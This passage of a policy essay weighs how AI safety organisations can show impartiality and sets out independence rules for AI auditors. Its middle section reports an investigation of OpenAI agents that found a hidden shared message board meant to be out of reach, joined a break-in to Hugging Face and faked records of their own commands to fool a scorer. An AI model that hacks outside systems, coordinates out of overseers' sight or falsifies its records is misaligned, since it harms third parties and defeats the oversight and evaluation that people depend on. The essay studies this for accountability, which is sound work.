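Setting out *options with costs* is the easiest of these practices to start. The organisation describes each serious option under the same headings, including doing nothing and the option it likes least, and says who would pay for each. Supporters of an option can then check whether they recognise its description. This makes the advice less persuasive than a recommendation, which may be all that an aide with ten minutes wants. Whether officials trust such a list more is unknown. The experiments on *Nature* and on the fictional climate scientist varied how far a source took sides, but neither tested a list of options.

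Publishing probabilities lets outsiders score an adviser's judgement. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An organisation that gave an 80% chance to a model passing some test by December scores 0.04 if one does and 0.64 if none does, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. An organisation can improve its average by choosing easy questions, so a fair check compares it with other forecasters on the same questions.

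Scoring an organisation's forecasts cannot settle the largest dispute, over the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, in time to be useful. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only one point. An organisation that forecast next year's models accurately would have shown good judgement about AI progress, but sceptics could still reasonably reject its estimate of the risk of extinction.

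The same study is a model for *review by known opponents*, but also a warning, because neither group's views moved much towards the other's. A more modest aim is to have a critic find errors before publication. The climate panel publishes its reviewers' comments along with the writers' replies, so readers can see which objections the writers rejected and why. An AI safety organisation could do this with an economist who opposes licensing. This would delay publication by some weeks, and the critic might refuse for fear of seeming to endorse the result. To avoid choosing a lenient critic, the organisation could ask its opponents to nominate one.

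To show that it *publishes findings that hurt its own case*, an organisation has to announce its tests before it knows the results. Outsiders can then compare the list with what it publishes and ask about anything missing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for audits of AI companies. The best evidence comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Before researchers had to register their plans, 17 of 30 trials reported a benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things changed over those years, but the drop is hard to explain if researchers had been reporting everything evenly before. The practice can hurt the organisation when an unwelcome result arrives in the week of a vote, and some results about weapons are too dangerous to publish.

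AI safety organisations sometimes publish such results. In 2025 METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, a result that sceptics of rapid AI progress quoted for months. But readers cannot tell from one example what an organisation has left unpublished, which is why the advance list matters.

A *correction record* shows what an organisation does after a mistake. SecureBio, a group that tests AI models for biological risks, publishes errata when it finds errors or changes its opinion, and promises a time-stamped log of changes to its rules. Opponents will quote these entries, but having no such system can also do harm. It hurt the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2010, when critics seized on a false statement in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. The panel then adopted a formal procedure for handling errors. A short list of corrections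 may mean careful work or a reluctance to admit mistakes, so it helps to also record the complaints that the organisation rejected.

*Hiring from both parties* gives an organisation staff who notice when a sentence will sound partisan. Outsiders can check the staff's careers and political donations, which are often public. But the organisation may hire only Republicans who already agree with it, and few people know both AI and Republican politics. Washington, D.C., law also forbids employers to discriminate by political affiliation, so an organisation there can recruit more widely but cannot reserve a post for a party member. Evidence is lacking that mixed staff produce fairer advice on AI, and of the six practices, outsiders learn least from this one about whether a particular report is impartial.

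### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research had to show that they were impartial while OpenAI controlled the evidence. The company asked them to analyse how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had already called for AI companies to log such incidents and open the worst of them to deeper investigation, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported.

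*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms on which two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated agents at OpenAI. The researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the agents.

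They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to answer. OpenAI added one of these, which asked whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from the last week. The terms excluded the agents' secret message boards during training since May, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public version except the general terms. It allowed that version to include 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

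The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, discovered a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had received hacking tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They believed it would check their transcripts for cheating, although OpenAI was running no such check, so they learned to fake records of their own commands. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked records, and all the fakes the investigators noticed were small tests.

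The best sign of fair handling is a check that the investigators ran on OpenAI's data. By their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to agents whose transcripts they had. Most of the attackers seemed to be missing, and the investigators reported this to OpenAI as a limitation. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, put the share it had supplied at roughly 30%, and then provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search. The final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Readers cannot rerun the test without the data, but they can judge its design, and investigators who wanted to please OpenAI would have had little reason to run it.

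Wijk and colleagues also published findings that weaken the most alarming reading. They searched for agents deceiving or evading people, and the strongest examples they knew of were aimed at Hugging Face or other targets of the hacking. They found no agent that had succeeded in erasing its past record, though they could not rule out that one had. They also accepted that the impossible tasks had helped push the agents towards cheating.

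The analysis itself is easier to doubt. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". The transcripts were so long that the team relied on AI agents to read them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent described a disguised malicious submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators noticed no lies but were "not confident we would have detected" them.

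The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Critics of company access have long suspected this kind of pressure, but few advisers admit to it in print. Readers still cannot tell which sentences it softened. Publishing OpenAI's requested edits, with the reasons for accepting each one, would have let readers see where the text changed and why.

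Cotra kept some of her opinions out of the joint report and published them in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She said they were hers alone, not those of her employer or fellow investigators. According to Mother Jones, she wrote in the newsletter that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Separating opinions from findings is good practice because a sceptic can accept the report's message counts and reject her estimate. An official who reads both may still wonder how far her opinions influenced the report's choice of examples.

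### How people received it

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found METR and Redwood's investigation far more revealing than the technical report OpenAI published the same day. He also thought the events confirmed the predictions of people who worry about AI, so his praise is weak evidence that the investigation would persuade people who don't share that worry.

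Some of the sharpest criticism concerned the terms of the investigation. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said it covered "arguably not even the most important parts", and that the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries have secrets too. Both spoke to The Indian Express for *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI replied that the collaboration set an important precedent and that it would improve its support for future investigations.

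Conservative critics objected to the investigators' backgrounds. The Stanford Review noted that Cotra had worked at Coefficient Giving and is married to Paul Christiano, whose organisation incubated METR. It also noted that Greenblatt had worked with the effective altruist careers group 80,000 Hours, and that Wijk had worked at two research groups in the same movement. It named no error in their findings. When Anthropic hired METR in September to investigate four break-ins by its own models, Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) added that Christiano had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. That bears more directly on independence than a student interest in effective altruism does, because it is a tie to the company under investigation. An organisation can disclose such ties itself, next to its statement about payment, and explain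 who checked the work of anyone who has them.

Officials mostly drew lessons about the law. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told The Indian Express that he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies do not have to report such events. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said after the White House agreement in September that "a little oversight" and external auditing would be appropriate, according to thezvi's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*.

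### Rules for auditors

If governments require audits of AI companies, someone will have to decide who counts as independent. Organisations that test models wrote one standard for this themselves, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which SecureBio helped to develop. Brundage and colleagues proposed stricter rules in January 2026. Their paper lists contributors from METR, Apollo Research and other groups that might carry out the audits. Some of these groups would therefore gain work from the paper's main recommendation, though its conflict-of-interest rules would bind them too.

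Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* describes the law's tests of independence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, has nearly the same tests for annual audits.

| Rules | Financial ties | Payment | Secrecy |
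|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Evaluator discloses funding and other conflicts | Never depends on results | Developer may not redact results to hide unfavourable findings |
| Brundage and colleagues | Lead auditor holds no direct shares in the company; other staff disclose theirs | Never depends on results; auditors should stop relying on the companies they audit | Board, executives and sometimes regulators get the full report |
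| Illinois law | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Never depends on results | State has no explicit right to the unredacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Neither side has a financial interest in the other | Never depends on results | Developer publishes a redacted report and justifies each redaction |

Every set of rules bans making an auditor's pay depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that the leading companies pay into a common fund so that no assessor depends on any single company, though the industry would still be paying for the assessments.

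By these standards, the Hugging Face investigation did well on payment and on describing its limits, but worse on scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen an inquiry when they find something new, and METR's team could not follow the agents into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also had a broader right to redact than SecureBio would accept, although the investigators state that, apart from the cuts they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

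Advisers can borrow from the rules for auditors even if they never audit anyone. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for reporting who the auditors are, how they were chosen and paid, what access they had and who reviewed their work. An organisation could give the same information about itself on the first page of a briefing. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client who supplies 10 or 15% of an auditor's fees as a threat to the auditor's independence. Some AI safety organisations get a far larger share of their funding from one donor, though the comparison is loose because a donor is not the company under audit.

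Rules that guard against bias towards companies can push auditors to overstate risks. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo continuing assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The department would have to revoke the licence if models that the assessor had verified proved too dangerous, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. The bill lists no matching penalty for false alarms, which would give an AI safety organisation that already leans towards worry another reason to exaggerate.

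Even an assessor with no ties or bias would have to make a judgement that none of these rules can check. The bill defines adequate protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two assessors could agree on how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon and which medicines it might help discover, but disagree about whether to release it. Similarly, a legislator could accept every number in METR's report and still oppose licensing because they fear state power more than rogue agents. An adviser can show that legislator how it reached its findings and state which values its recommendation assumes, but the legislator may not share those values.
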